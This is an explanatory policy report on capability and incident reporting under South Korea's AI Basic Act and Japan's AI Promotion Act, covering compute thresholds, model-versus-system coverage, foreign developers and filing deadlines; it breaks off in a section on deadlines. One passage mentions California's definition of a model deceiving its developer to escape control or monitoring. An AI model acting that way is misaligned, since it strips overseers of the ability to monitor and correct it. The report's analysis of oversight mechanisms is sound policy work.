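# Reporting obligations in South Korea's AI Basic Act and Japan's AI Promotion Act

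## What counts as a capability report, and the two laws in outline

South Korea and Japan were the first two countries in the Asia-Pacific region to pass general laws on artificial intelligence. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires the developers of some very large AI systems to submit the results of their safety work to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which administers the act. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 has no such requirement and relies on companies to cooperate with officials' requests. The main purpose of both laws is to help an AI industry grow, but they also affect how much each government learns when a company discovers that one of its models can do something dangerous.

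Developers usually make such discoveries in their own tests, before anyone outside the company has seen the model. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, warns that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper calls for mandatory reporting of capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, with legal protection for employees who blow the whistle. Capabilities and incidents are separate items, and a law can easily cover only one of them.

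### Four kinds of information

Suppose a developer builds a closed copy of a corporate computer network and tells its new model to break in without further help. The model finds a weak point, steals a password and moves from machine to machine until it controls the network. The test has harmed nobody outside the company, and the model is not yet on sale.

The test result is a capability finding, meaning a developer's evidence that a model can do something dangerous, whether or not harm has occurred. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), a proposal for what developers should disclose, puts such evidence in a category of "dual-use and dangerous capabilities", along with biological capabilities, deception and long-term planning. Dual-use capabilities are useful to both defenders and attackers. A capability finding helps a government because it comes early, when officials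 who hear of the break-in can still ask for a delay or warn the people who run hospitals and power grids.

An incident report is a notice to government that an AI system has caused harm or failed seriously. The developer in the example has no incident to report until somebody uses the model against a real network. South Korea's ministry also defines an AI safety incident in a way that excludes a break-in on a test network. The definition is in its 2026 draft safety notice, which sets binding rules on how to carry out the act's safety duty. BSA's *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026), a software industry association's comments on the draft, gives the definition as a case in which a risk has actually materialised through a malfunction or similar cause, or in which serious harm to public safety has occurred.

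Lawmakers can define reportable incidents more broadly. According to BSA's summary, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act counts a model deceiving its developer to escape control or monitoring as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. But that part of the definition excludes behaviour that arises in an evaluation designed to provoke it, so such a test result would not count even under this broader definition.

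In a periodic compliance file, a company shows that it has done what a law requires, such as having a procedure for identifying risks, naming the people responsible and running tests. The company sends the file to the government at a set date or milestone, or keeps it for inspection. The file might document the break-in with full logs, or with one line recording that a team assessed cyber risk and judged it acceptable. Either could satisfy a rule about process. Under the Korean act, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, providers of the largest systems submit their results to the minister, while companies offering high-impact AI (AI used in listed fields such as lending or hiring that may seriously affect life, safety or basic rights) keep their own documentation.

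Public transparency documents, such as published safety frameworks, reports that accompany a new model, and notices telling users that a product runs on AI, are written for everyone. A developer might disclose that its model crossed an internal threshold for cyber risk but withhold the break-in method, because publishing it would help attackers. Officials see these documents at the same time as the public, often without the details they would most want.

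### Five questions, and who has to move first

A reader can compare any two reporting channels by asking who must report, what triggers the report, what it must contain, who receives it and by when, and what happens if the company does not report.

President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, shows how capability reporting worked in the US. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the order covered organisations developing models above 10^26 operations of training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These organisations had to notify the government of plans to train such a model, outline how they would reduce the hazards, and disclose the results of red-team exercises, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. The exercises covered biological and cyber threats and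 the capacity for self-replication. The required disclosures would have included the break-in result.

Of the five, the trigger is probably the hardest to write down. Anyone with the training records can count operations, but that count is only a rough proxy for danger. A trigger based on the dangerous ability itself would be more direct, but *The Closing Window* concedes that it is difficult to translate benchmark results into a level of risk and harder still to set clear red lines. Unless the rule specifies whether, for example, one success in fifty attempts against an undefended network counts as a reportable ability, the developer will decide.

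*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), which proposes an early warning system for advanced AI, is more specific than most about what a report should contain. Under the proposal, a report should identify the model and its developer, or the outside evaluator who did the testing; mark how sensitive the information is; fully describe the dual-use evaluations and their results; and include information about training compute. It should leave out the model's architecture, which is commercially sensitive and worth stealing. The proposal also calls for sanctions for missing or inaccurate reports and a way to check them. Checking matters as much as sanctions because a government cannot punish a failure to report a test it doesn't know about.

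Reports need not go to only one ministry. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes sending details of development and deployment only to government, and sharing information on risks and mitigations with other developers and independent experts as well as government. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

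A difference in who has to act first underlies all five questions. A filing duty is a legal duty to send information to the government without being asked. An information request is a government's demand or invitation, binding or not, for a company to supply information. A filing duty requires the developer, who knows about the break-in, to report it, whereas a request has to come from an official who already suspects enough to pick the right company and ask the right question. A ministry that has never heard of the test will probably ask about something else.

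Requests require nothing of a company until one arrives, and they can cover details that no standard form includes. Filing duties can also backfire. BSA, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warns that a duty to report every risk that materialises, however minor, could lead companies to assess fewer risks. BSA has an obvious interest in lighter duties, but the mechanism is plausible. It seems stronger for capability findings than for the incidents BSA had in mind, because a company can avoid a finding by not running the test but can't simply choose to have no accidents.

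South Korea has a filing duty for the largest systems and lets the ministry demand documents from companies it suspects of a breach. Japan's government can only make requests, often through administrative guidance, which under Japanese law is a request or advice from an authority that the recipient may lawfully decline.

Companies may also report voluntarily, and some have published their intention to do so in safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades those documents, gave one developer 50% for sharing information with governments and industry peers because its wording was vague. The company "aims to" inform the authorities if a model reaches a critical capability level that poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Because this covers only "unmitigated" risk, a developer that found the break-in ability, added safeguards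 and considered the problem solved would have no reason under this wording to tell anyone.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

The full English title of South Korea's act is the Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and the Establishment of Foundation for Trustworthiness. Many writers call it the AI Framework Act, following a convention for translating Korean statutes. The translator's note to CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025) explains this convention.

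South Korea's AI Basic Act took more than four years to pass. Lawmakers first tabled a version in July 2020, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the National Assembly elected in 2024 merged 19 bills into one text. That text cleared the science and communications committee on 26 November 2024 and the judiciary committee on 17 December, and the full Assembly passed it on 26 December. Although President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and the Assembly impeached him that month, Choi reports overwhelming support for the act from both sides in *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*. The government promulgated the act on 21 January 2025, which is why some English accounts date its passage to that month. It took effect on 22 January 2026.

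Under Article 1, the act's purposes are to protect human rights and dignity, improve quality of life and strengthen national competitiveness. On the day the act took effect, Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported the ministry's view that the law exists primarily to foster growth in the domestic AI sector, with baseline safeguards added. Lee (2026), in *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*, notes that Korean lawmakers often describe 80 to 90% of the act as promotion. The article list published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) is roughly consistent with that figure. Of the 46 articles, six (Articles 31 to 36) contain the duties of companies, and three more deal with investigations, penalties and fines. Much of the rest concerns training data, data centres, start-ups, skilled workers and the public bodies responsible for these areas, including an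 AI safety institute that tests AI models and studies their risks.

The duties fall on AI business operators, the act's term for companies that develop AI or offer products and services using it. Providers of generative AI must label its output and tell users that they are dealing with AI. Operators of high-impact AI must manage its risks and keep records. Article 32 imposes the safety duty for what is usually called high-performance AI, meaning systems that are trained with at least 10^26 operations, use state-of-the-art technology and risk broad and serious effects on life, safety or basic rights. Of these three sets of duties, only Article 32 requires companies to send safety results to the ministry routinely.

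South Korea's act followed a European model. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, attributes this choice partly to the ministry, which wanted a law quickly and wanted AI within its remit, and partly to the need to win over citizen groups and progressive lawmakers who favoured strict safeguards. By the time the act was due to take effect, governments elsewhere were loosening their plans for regulation, and South Korea had set itself the goal of becoming one of the world's top three AI powers. The ministry changed the logic of the regime through administrative rules rather than asking the Assembly for a softer statute. Park criticises this approach for blurring the division of responsibility between developers and the companies that deploy their models. As a result of the ministry's approach, developers cannot tell from the act alone what they have to file, because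 the thresholds and details are in the safety notice and the Enforcement Decree, the presidential decree that fills in what the act leaves open.

The Assembly has since amended the act but left reporting largely unchanged. It merged nine revision bills into one and passed it on 30 December 2025. The amendment was promulgated on 20 January 2026, and some provisions took effect with the main act on 22 January. Those that needed further rules were due to start on 21 July, according to Shin & Kim's law firm note *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). The note and MLex's *First amendment to South Korea's AI Basic Act approved* (2025) describe changes that promote AI: a renamed presidential council, new research institutes, preference for AI products in public purchasing, and help with costs for people who find AI hard to use or afford. Neither source lists a change to the safety duty.

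### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan moved faster. The Cabinet submitted its bill on 28 February 2025, the House of Representatives passed it on 24 April, and the House of Councillors passed it on 28 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The government promulgated it on 4 June as Act No. 53 of 2025, and most of it took effect the same day. The last two chapters, on a national AI plan and a new cabinet body, required a cabinet order to take effect. JST's *AI Strategic Headquarters launched with Minoru Kiuchi in charge* (2025) reports that the act came into full effect with these chapters on 1 September 2025.

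The government's one-page summary, Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion of Research and Development*, gives as reasons for the Act that Japan is behind in developing and using AI, that many citizens are worried about it, and that the country should become the friendliest place in the world to develop and use it. A ranking cited in Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* supports the first point, putting Japan twelfth in the world for private AI investment.

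Japan's AI Promotion Act is a "fundamental law", a type of statute that sets principles and assigns tasks to the state but leaves detailed rules for private parties to other instruments. Most of its 28 articles give tasks to the government. The state is to fund research, share computing facilities, train people, write guidelines and gather information. The AI Strategic Headquarters, a cabinet body made up of the Prime Minister, who chairs it, and all other ministers, drafts the national plan and coordinates the work. Only Article 7 is devoted to companies. It requires every "utilization business operator", meaning anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, to cooperate with government measures. The act contains no fines, compute threshold or filing duty. Japan has an AI safety institute too, but the act doesn't mention it.

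The basic principles in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025) do address safety. One paragraph covers AI developed or used for wrong purposes or by inappropriate methods, and gives crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement as examples. These are harms that people do with AI or suffer from it. The drafters do not seem to have considered a model that can break into a network but has harmed nobody.

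### Two middle powers

In international relations, a middle power is a state with real economic and diplomatic weight that cannot set the terms for everyone else as the largest powers can. In AI, the term describes a country that has its own capable companies and researchers but does not host most frontier developers. South Korea and Japan both fit this description, and developers elsewhere, mainly in the United States and China, build most of the leading models.

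This is awkward for a reporting law, because the break-in test is more likely to take place in California than in Seoul or Osaka, and the people who know the result will work for a foreign company with other governments to think about first. South Korea's act addresses the problem by covering conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act* explains. Larger foreign companies without a Korean office must also appoint a domestic representative, whose tasks include submitting the safety results. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a guide for American exporters, therefore advises companies to deal with compliance before they launch in Korea. The Japanese act has no article on conduct abroad and does not require a domestic representative.

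Even the Korean act applies only where there is a link to Korea. A model that has run only on its developer's test network has no Korean users and arguably no effect on the Korean market. Its developer could leave a finding about the model's capabilities unreported for months before the act applied.

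## South Korea: which developers and models fall under the safety duty

A developer can largely determine from its own training records whether Article 32 applies. It has to establish whether its system meets three conditions in the Enforcement Decree, whether it or a later company is responsible for the system, and, if it operates from abroad, whether the act applies to it.

### The three conditions

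The Enforcement Decree took effect with the act on 22 January 2026. It limits the safety duty to systems that meet all of these conditions:

- the compute used to train the system adds up to at least 10^26 operations;
- the system uses the most advanced AI technology; and
- the system risks broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety and basic rights.

A system must meet all three conditions to fall under Article 32. The conditions remained in place after the decree was amended on 20 July 2026 (DLA Piper, *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*). *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산* (김, 2026) still listed all three in November.

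Commentary from before January 2026 can mislead, because someone who read only the draft decree could conclude that compute was the only condition. As BSA's (2025) comments to the ministry show, the decree drafts of late 2025 contained only the compute threshold, and the conditions on technology and risk were in a draft of the safety notice. Moving those two conditions into the decree made them harder to change, since the ministry can rewrite its own notice but a presidential decree has to go through the cabinet.

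The act's threshold of 10^26 operations is a total that builds up over training, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) and the law firm Cooley correctly report. Eichen, in a guide to the act for the privacy association IAPP, makes the more basic mistake of giving the threshold in operations per second, as do Lee and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 after about 29 days. If the threshold were a speed, a developer would need two and a half million such clusters to reach it, so the duty would apply to nobody.

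The technology condition is much vaguer. The 2025 draft notice, as BSA quotes it, referred to the most advanced of the AI technologies in current use. Meeting the condition therefore depends on how a system compares with the rest of the field at a given moment, but the published accounts of the rule give no benchmark score or other test for this comparison. A system might meet the condition at launch and stop meeting it two years later because newer techniques have overtaken it, even though it would be just as able to break into a corporate network.

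The risk condition is closest to the purpose of the duty, which Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content* describes as preventing major damage if highly advanced AI becomes uncontrollable. But the condition also covers basic rights, which under the Korean constitution include equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property. It is therefore limited mainly by the words "broad and serious". The act also does not define safety. 김종성 and 홍준호 (2026), in *A Legal Analysis of the Concept of Safety under Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that the term appears in several provisions but not among the definitions in Article 2, which leaves the scope of the safety duty unclear.

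Article 32 requires developers to identify and assess risks, but a developer needs at least a rough risk assessment to know whether Article 32 applies. A capability finding such as the network break-in would be good evidence that a system meets the risk condition. A developer that has not run the test has less evidence and could more easily conclude, in good faith, that its system does not meet the condition.

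It is also unclear whether the conditions apply to a model or to a system. A model is the trained network, while a system combines one or more models with other components for a particular use. Article 32 refers to systems, which the act defines as inferring results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions "with various levels of autonomy and adaptability" (CSET's translation). Training compute, however, is a property of a model. BSA gives the example of a large language model that companies build into hundreds of products, including translation tools and chatbots. If the duty applies to systems, each product might count as trained with 10^26 operations. BSA wants the ministry to confirm that the duty applies to the model, which seems the more workable reading.

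The ministry does not appear to have named any model that meets the conditions. On the day the act took effect, officials presented the duty as the world's first of its kind, Jie reported, but detailed accounts of the law published between January and November 2026 name no qualifying model. Developers must assess whether their own models qualify, and can use the guidelines that the ministry released on 22 January. These guidelines address which systems and companies the duty covers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance Guidelines*. A company that is unsure whether its system is high-impact AI can ask the ministry to confirm it under Article 33, but the list of articles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026) includes no equivalent for high-performance AI.

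### Counting the operations

Developers and outside analysts usually estimate training compute with a short formula:

compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, the model makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, which gives the factor of six.

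For example, a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens would use 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations under the formula, which is 4% below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer then uses another 5 × 10^24 operations to train the model further, for example to follow instructions and to solve problems by trial and error, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model meets the compute condition. For a model of this size, that is equivalent to training on about 2.1 trillion more tokens.

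The result depends on which computation the developer has to count. The draft safety notice, which BSA (2026) quotes in its comments to the ministry, includes all computation related to training, explicitly including data preparation and fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a task or style. The 5 × 10^24 operations in the example therefore count, and a developer cannot stay under the threshold by counting only the first long training run.

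Cleaning text files takes little compute, but data preparation may also include using existing models to write training text for new ones. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, because the model's parameters are not adjusted. If a model with one trillion active parameters writes two trillion tokens, it uses 2 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^12) = 4 × 10^24 operations, enough to bring a total of 9.6 × 10^25 up to the threshold. The quoted wording does not make clear whether this kind of text generation counts as data preparation, and the answer could decide whether a model near the threshold falls under the duty.

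The draft also lets developers exclude computation that did not substantially contribute to an actual improvement in the AI's performance. Suppose the developer in the example had spent 10^25 operations on an earlier run, found a fault in the data and started again from scratch. The first long phase of training comes to 1.06 × 10^26 operations with the failed run and 9.6 × 10^25 without it. Excluding the failed run seems reasonable because it added nothing to the final parameters. But the engineers presumably learned from the fault, and one could argue that this improved the next model. BSA complains that the draft doesn't define a substantial contribution, and it is right that companies need a definition.

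The vagueness is awkward for officials too, because the developer has the training logs and initially decides what to leave out of the figure. To check it, an official would need to know the number of chips, how long they ran and what each run was for, and little of this is visible from outside the company.

### A Korean model measured against the line

The government's national foundation model project supports Korean companies in building large models with domestic technology. Upstage, one of the companies that entered it, reported around the start of 2026 that its Solar Open model has about 102 billion parameters and was trained on 19.7 trillion tokens. The model has a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network, about 12 billion parameters, for each token. The formula should use this active parameter count, since the other parameters perform no operations on that token.

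This gives 6 × (1.2 × 10^10) × (1.97 × 10^13), or about 1.4 × 10^24 operations. The model would need about 70 times as much compute to reach the threshold. Counting all 102 billion parameters, though the model doesn't use them all on every token, would raise the total to 1.2 × 10^25, about an eighth of the threshold. The estimate leaves out later training and data preparation, but these would have to use far more compute than the main training run to change the result. A successor with ten times the active parameters and twice the tokens would use about 2.8 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold.

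Article 32, the Korean law's strictest safety rule, probably does not yet apply to the models that the Korean state is paying to develop, and for now it matters most to foreign developers. Nam (2026), in *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, reports that doubts grew in August about whether the state-funded models could compete with the world's best, and that Ha Jung-woo, the new vice chairman of the presidential AI council, called for a review of whether the state project was still viable.

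### When another company changes the model

The Article 32 duty normally falls on the developer that trained a model, not on companies that build on it. According to Eichen, developing a system includes modifying it in ways that significantly affect its performance. A company that pays a contractor to build a system may also count as its developer if it has enough control over the design.

Under the draft safety notice, a company whose substantial modification brings AI within the three conditions takes on the full Article 32 duty. Suppose Company A trains the 400-billion-parameter model described above, stops at 9.6 × 10^25 operations and makes the model available to others. Company B then fine-tunes it with another 5 × 10^24 operations, about 5% of the total. If the technology and risk conditions also hold, Company B must identify and reduce risks over the system's whole life, including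 the training that Company A carried out. Company A has no Article 32 duty for its own model, because that model is below the compute threshold.

BSA objects that this puts the burden of documentation on the party that knows least about how the AI was built. Fine-tuning a model does not give a company access to the original training data, the architecture or earlier evaluation results. BSA proposes that a company that modifies a model should be responsible only for risks from its own changes, and that the original developer should not automatically be responsible for what others do later.

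The complaint is fair, but the proposed remedy would make Company B responsible only for its own changes. If Company A is below the threshold, neither company would then have to assess the abilities the model acquired in the first 95% of its training, which probably include the most dangerous ones. Requiring Company A to give Company B its test results would be a better remedy, though it would place a new obligation on a developer that Article 32 does not currently cover.

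BSA also fears that routine adjustments could trigger the duty by accident. This would probably be rare. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on one billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, or 0.0024% of the threshold. Company B would need more than 1,600 jobs of that size to bring Company A's model up to the threshold, so ordinary fine-tuning matters only when the original model is already extremely close to it. But Company B may be unable to tell how close the model is, because many developers keep parameter and token counts secret.

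The ministry's guidelines approach modification differently. Eichen's examples of changes that can make a later company responsible include:

- retraining a third or more of the parameters (Eichen has "retaining", but a company that only keeps parameters has not modified anything);
- fine-tuning that changes the system's scope or risks;
- changes to its architecture;
- integration with high-impact AI; and
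- deployment in new settings that widen its use.

Integration and wider deployment may add no training compute, in which case they can't take a model over the 10^26 threshold. They are more relevant to a model already over it, where a new use could create the broad and serious risk that the original developer had ruled out. If a hospital group connects such a model to its patient systems, the hospital group may be the one that has to comply. The guidelines are not binding, but the notice will be once the ministry adopts it. BSA says the draft does not explain how the two relate.

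### Developers outside Korea

Article 4 extends the act to conduct abroad that affects Korea, so an American company that trains a model in Texas and sells access to it in Seoul is subject to Article 32 on the same terms as a Korean company.

Two things make it hard to apply the safety duty to a model that nobody in Korea can use yet. The model lacks a link to Korea, and the company that built it may not count as a developer under the act. Eichen and Cooley both summarise the act's definition of a developer as a business that develops AI and provides it, and a company that is still testing its model internally has arguably not provided anything. The company might already be an AI business operator because of its older products, but the ministry would still have to read Article 4 broadly to make a finding about the unreleased model.

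A foreign government could deliberately produce the same result through export controls. In his August press conference, Ha said the United States had placed an export control on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model in June and warned that such controls could return. Blocking a model from Korean users because of its capabilities also weakens the connection that would bring its developer under the Korean act. The ministry could then have the least access to information about the models that most concern other governments.

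Article 4 excludes AI developed and used only for national defence or security from the act, and leaves the details to the Enforcement Decree. Because of the word "only", a developer that sells one general-purpose model to both banks and the armed forces cannot rely on the exclusion for the banks' version. A model that a contractor builds solely for military cyber operations could fall outside the act however much compute went into it, and any finding about its abilities would have to reach the government through defence channels.

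Under Article 36, a foreign company without an address or office in Korea needs a domestic representative if it meets any one of these tests, which Cooley sets out:

| Measure | Period | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | Previous year | 1 trillion won (about US$681 million) |
| Revenue from AI services | Previous year | 10 billion won (about US$6.8 million) |
| Average daily users in Korea | Last three months of the previous year | 1 million |

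The company must report the appointment to the ministry in writing, as Choi notes, and can be fined if it appoints nobody. The representative submits the safety results and responds to official inquiries. If the representative breaks the law in either task, Article 36 treats the breach as the company's own. BSA had asked the ministry to clarify that the representative is a point of contact with no legal liability for the company's actions. Cooley nevertheless describes the representative as legally responsible for responding to inquiries and safety reports, so a local firm that takes on the role will want its contract to settle the question of liability.

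The size tests are separate from the three conditions, so a company can meet one set without meeting the other. A large software group with no Korean office may need a representative because of its worldwide revenue, even if it has never trained its own model. Conversely, a new laboratory with no revenue last year might train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and open it to Korean customers in March. Article 32 could apply at once, but the laboratory would not meet any of the three size tests because they are based on the previous year, when it had no business. It would then have to send its safety results to the ministry without having to appoint a representative in Korea to do so.

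Industry groups object to the tests for other reasons. BSA wants the revenue figures to count only sales to Korean users, which would exempt large companies that do little business in the country. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that generally opposes broad technology regulation, proposes dropping the size tests and applying stricter oversight only to providers of high-impact AI, whether Korean or foreign. This would weaken the safety duty, because a general-purpose model with dangerous cyber abilities may not count as high-impact AI, a category the act ties to uses in listed fields.

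### Does the compute line catch the right models?

The compute threshold is the only one of the three conditions that gives a developer a number to check. A model below the threshold is outside Article 32 even if it clearly meets the other two conditions, so the value of the safety duty depends a good deal on whether the most dangerous models are above it.

Recent evidence from a leading developer suggests that many frontier models fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations. In "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026), Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer operations than this in training. Some of these models could do things no earlier model could. Anthropic attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms and says that public estimates of its training compute have typically been too high.

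Suppose one of these models, trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, had broken into the test network. The developer would have no duty under Article 32 to tell the ministry, even though the break-in would be strong evidence on the risk condition and at least some evidence on the technology condition. A ministry that relied on the high public estimates might assume that Article 32 covered a model when the developer's own records showed that it did not.

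Anthropic's figure may not follow the Korean counting rules. If it leaves out data preparation that the draft notice includes, some models could move above the threshold. But a model at half the threshold would reach it only if the omitted items equaled everything already counted, so the difference in method is unlikely to bring most of these models under the safety duty.

Industry bodies had already criticised the threshold as too blunt, and other critics had called it too high. BSA argued in 2025 that training compute does not correlate directly with a model's risk, that technical progress would soon make any fixed number obsolete, and that repeated revisions would make investment harder to plan, especially for smaller companies. ITIF called compute an unreliable predictor of risk and wanted it removed from Article 32. IAPP describes the threshold as part of a strategy to apply the rules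 to as few companies as possible. The threshold is ten times the 10^25 at which the European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Lee reports that civil society groups also regard the act's thresholds as ineffective.

Some of the industry case is weaker than it looks. BSA's 2025 comments criticize the threshold for treating every large model as dangerous, but under the final decree a large model is covered only if it also poses a broad and serious risk. BSA's 2026 comments list all three conditions but, a page later, describe any AI above the compute line as covered, which may be how companies expect the ministry to apply the rule. The concern for small companies is also hard to believe. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 per hour, and a company that can afford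 such a training run can presumably afford legal advice too.

BSA's claim that the threshold will become outdated is much stronger, although the danger is that it will miss capable models, the reverse of what industry usually stresses. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today will take 10^26 next year and 5 × 10^25, half the threshold, the year after. The later model would be just as able to break into the network. Companies are also building larger clusters, so more models may cross the threshold over the same period. The threshold could then cover a growing number of models while missing newer, more efficient ones with the same abilities.

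There is still a reasonable case for counting compute. A developer can forecast the total before training starts, which leaves time to prepare. The count does not depend on anyone's view of what is dangerous, and a developer cannot lower it by declining to run a safety test. Compute also remains closely connected to progress. Even Anthropic's statement calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The threshold works well as a simple first filter that spares thousands of small developers any paperwork, but its weakness is that Article 32 has no second criterion to cover a model that the filter misses.

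BSA proposed an alternative, a simplified procedure that would let a developer above the line use test results and technical documents to show that its model did not pose a serious risk. This might give the ministry better information about large models, but it would only remove models from the duty, not add any. ITIF proposed that the Korean AI safety institute test systems after deployment in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish the results. Independent testing would help the government check what companies say, but it would begin after release, when the developer might have known about a dangerous ability for months.

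Other jurisdictions use criteria besides compute. 김 notes that the European Union considers a model's capabilities and reach, and that some American states consider the developer's size. South Korea could keep the 10^26 threshold and also cover models that show specified dangerous abilities, regardless of compute. Developers of efficient models could then fall under the duty if their models were found to have these abilities, although this would give developers some incentive not to look for them. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would be easier to draft. It would cover the 8 × 10^25 model in the example but not Solar Open at 1.4 × 10^24, and it would become outdated in the same way as the current threshold.

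In March 2026 the ministry set up a working group on improving the act, with members from universities, industry associations and civil society. BSA, which takes part, expects the group to consider whether cumulative compute is still the right criterion, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and which companies should carry it. BSA has asked the ministry to delay the safety notice until the group has finished and any amendments are settled, because companies might otherwise build compliance procedures around rules that soon change. But a delay would leave developers near the 10^26 threshold, which is already in force, without binding rules on what to count toward it.

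## South Korea: what a covered developer must file, and when

Article 32 requires the developer of a covered system to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a risk management system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister (Chambers, *A Blueprint for AI Governance*). These duties already apply, but details such as dates and the contents of each report are left to lower-ranking documents, and the ministry does not appear to have finished the most important of these.

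### Which documents bind

Four documents govern the safety duty. The law firm Baker Botts ranks them, from the act down to the guidelines, in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, its summary of the drafts that the ministry released in September 2025.

| Document | Status | What it settles about the safety duty |
|---|---|---|
| Article 32 of the act | Binding | The three tasks |
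| Article 24 of the Enforcement Decree | Binding | The three conditions for coverage |
| Safety notice | Draft; binding once the ministry adopts it | Definitions, counting of compute, incident deadlines |
| Guidelines on the safety duty | Published, not binding | Methods, examples and forms |

The notice will bind companies because Article 32(3) leaves the specific methods of compliance to it, as BSA explains in its 2026 comments. A developer can depart from the guidelines without breaking a rule, although the ministry intends them to shape practice. The guidelines also contain most of the practical help. According to Baker Botts, the 2025 draft offered three ways to measure training compute (a theoretical estimate, a statistical estimate and a count from hardware logs) and good practice for red-teaming and handling incidents.

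The ministry has published at least two drafts of the notice, the first in September 2025. When the act took effect four months later, Cooley still expected further rules on high-performance AI. The ministry then consulted on another draft, and BSA responded on 24 August 2026. There is no sign that the ministry had adopted that draft by mid-November. On 14 November, 김 described the Korean safety duty based on the act and the decree, without mentioning a notice. The government approved a revised decree in July, but the changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern public purchasing and support for AI, not safety.

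A developer covered by Article 32 must currently submit results but, as far as the published summaries show, has no binding deadline for doing so.

### The results file

Suppose the model that broke into its developer's test network meets all three conditions. The developer first identifies the risk by recording that the model can take over a corporate network without help. It then has to assess how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, because the 2026 draft, as BSA quotes it, defines risk as the possibility and severity of harm to people's life, physical safety or basic rights at any point in the AI lifecycle.

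The likelihood depends heavily on how many attempts the developer assumes an attacker will make. If the model succeeded once in fifty attempts, the developer could truthfully report a success rate of 2%. But if attempts are independent, an attacker's chance of at least one success is about 64% in fifty attempts (1 − 0.98^50) and about 98% in two hundred. An official who saw only the 2% would badly underestimate the danger, and the quoted definition does not specify which figure a developer should report.

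The developer then reduces the risk, for example by training the model to refuse such requests, limiting access to vetted customers or monitoring accounts for signs of an attack. It should retest the model afterwards, because the file ought to show how much risk remains.

According to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a developer must submit the results of identifying, assessing and mitigating risks, and of setting up its risk management system. A file that described only the safeguards would be incomplete. The Korean duty is therefore broader than the voluntary promise quoted earlier, which was to tell the authorities only about "unmitigated" risks. A Korean file should include the break-in even if the developer believes it has solved the problem.

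It is less clear how much detail about the break-in the file must include. Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) reports that the draft guidelines covered how to document the results, what evidence to provide and how to submit it. If the final guidelines call for test records, a cooperative developer will probably send them. A less cooperative one could write only that its team had found a significant cyber ability, added safeguards and judged the remaining risk acceptable. The ministry would then have to ask for the success rate and test conditions.

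Foreign developers will probably adapt documents they have already written for other governments. Bae, Kim & Lee note that the draft guidelines referred to EU and American standards to make this easier, and Baker Botts adds that the 2025 drafts mapped Korean duties to the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards agency. An early commentary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university, expressed hope that the ministry would consider the international standards ISO/IEC 23894 and 42001. Reusing documents saves money and lets officials compare what a company tells different governments. But these frameworks mostly concern how a company manages risk, so a developer could follow one carefully and still write very little about what a particular model did in a particular test.

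#### When the file is due

The September 2025 draft of the notice set filing deadlines, which Baker Botts gives as three months after confirmation, one month after a material change or a new risk, and seven days after a serious incident, with annual submissions after that. "Confirmation" presumably means when the developer establishes that its system is covered.

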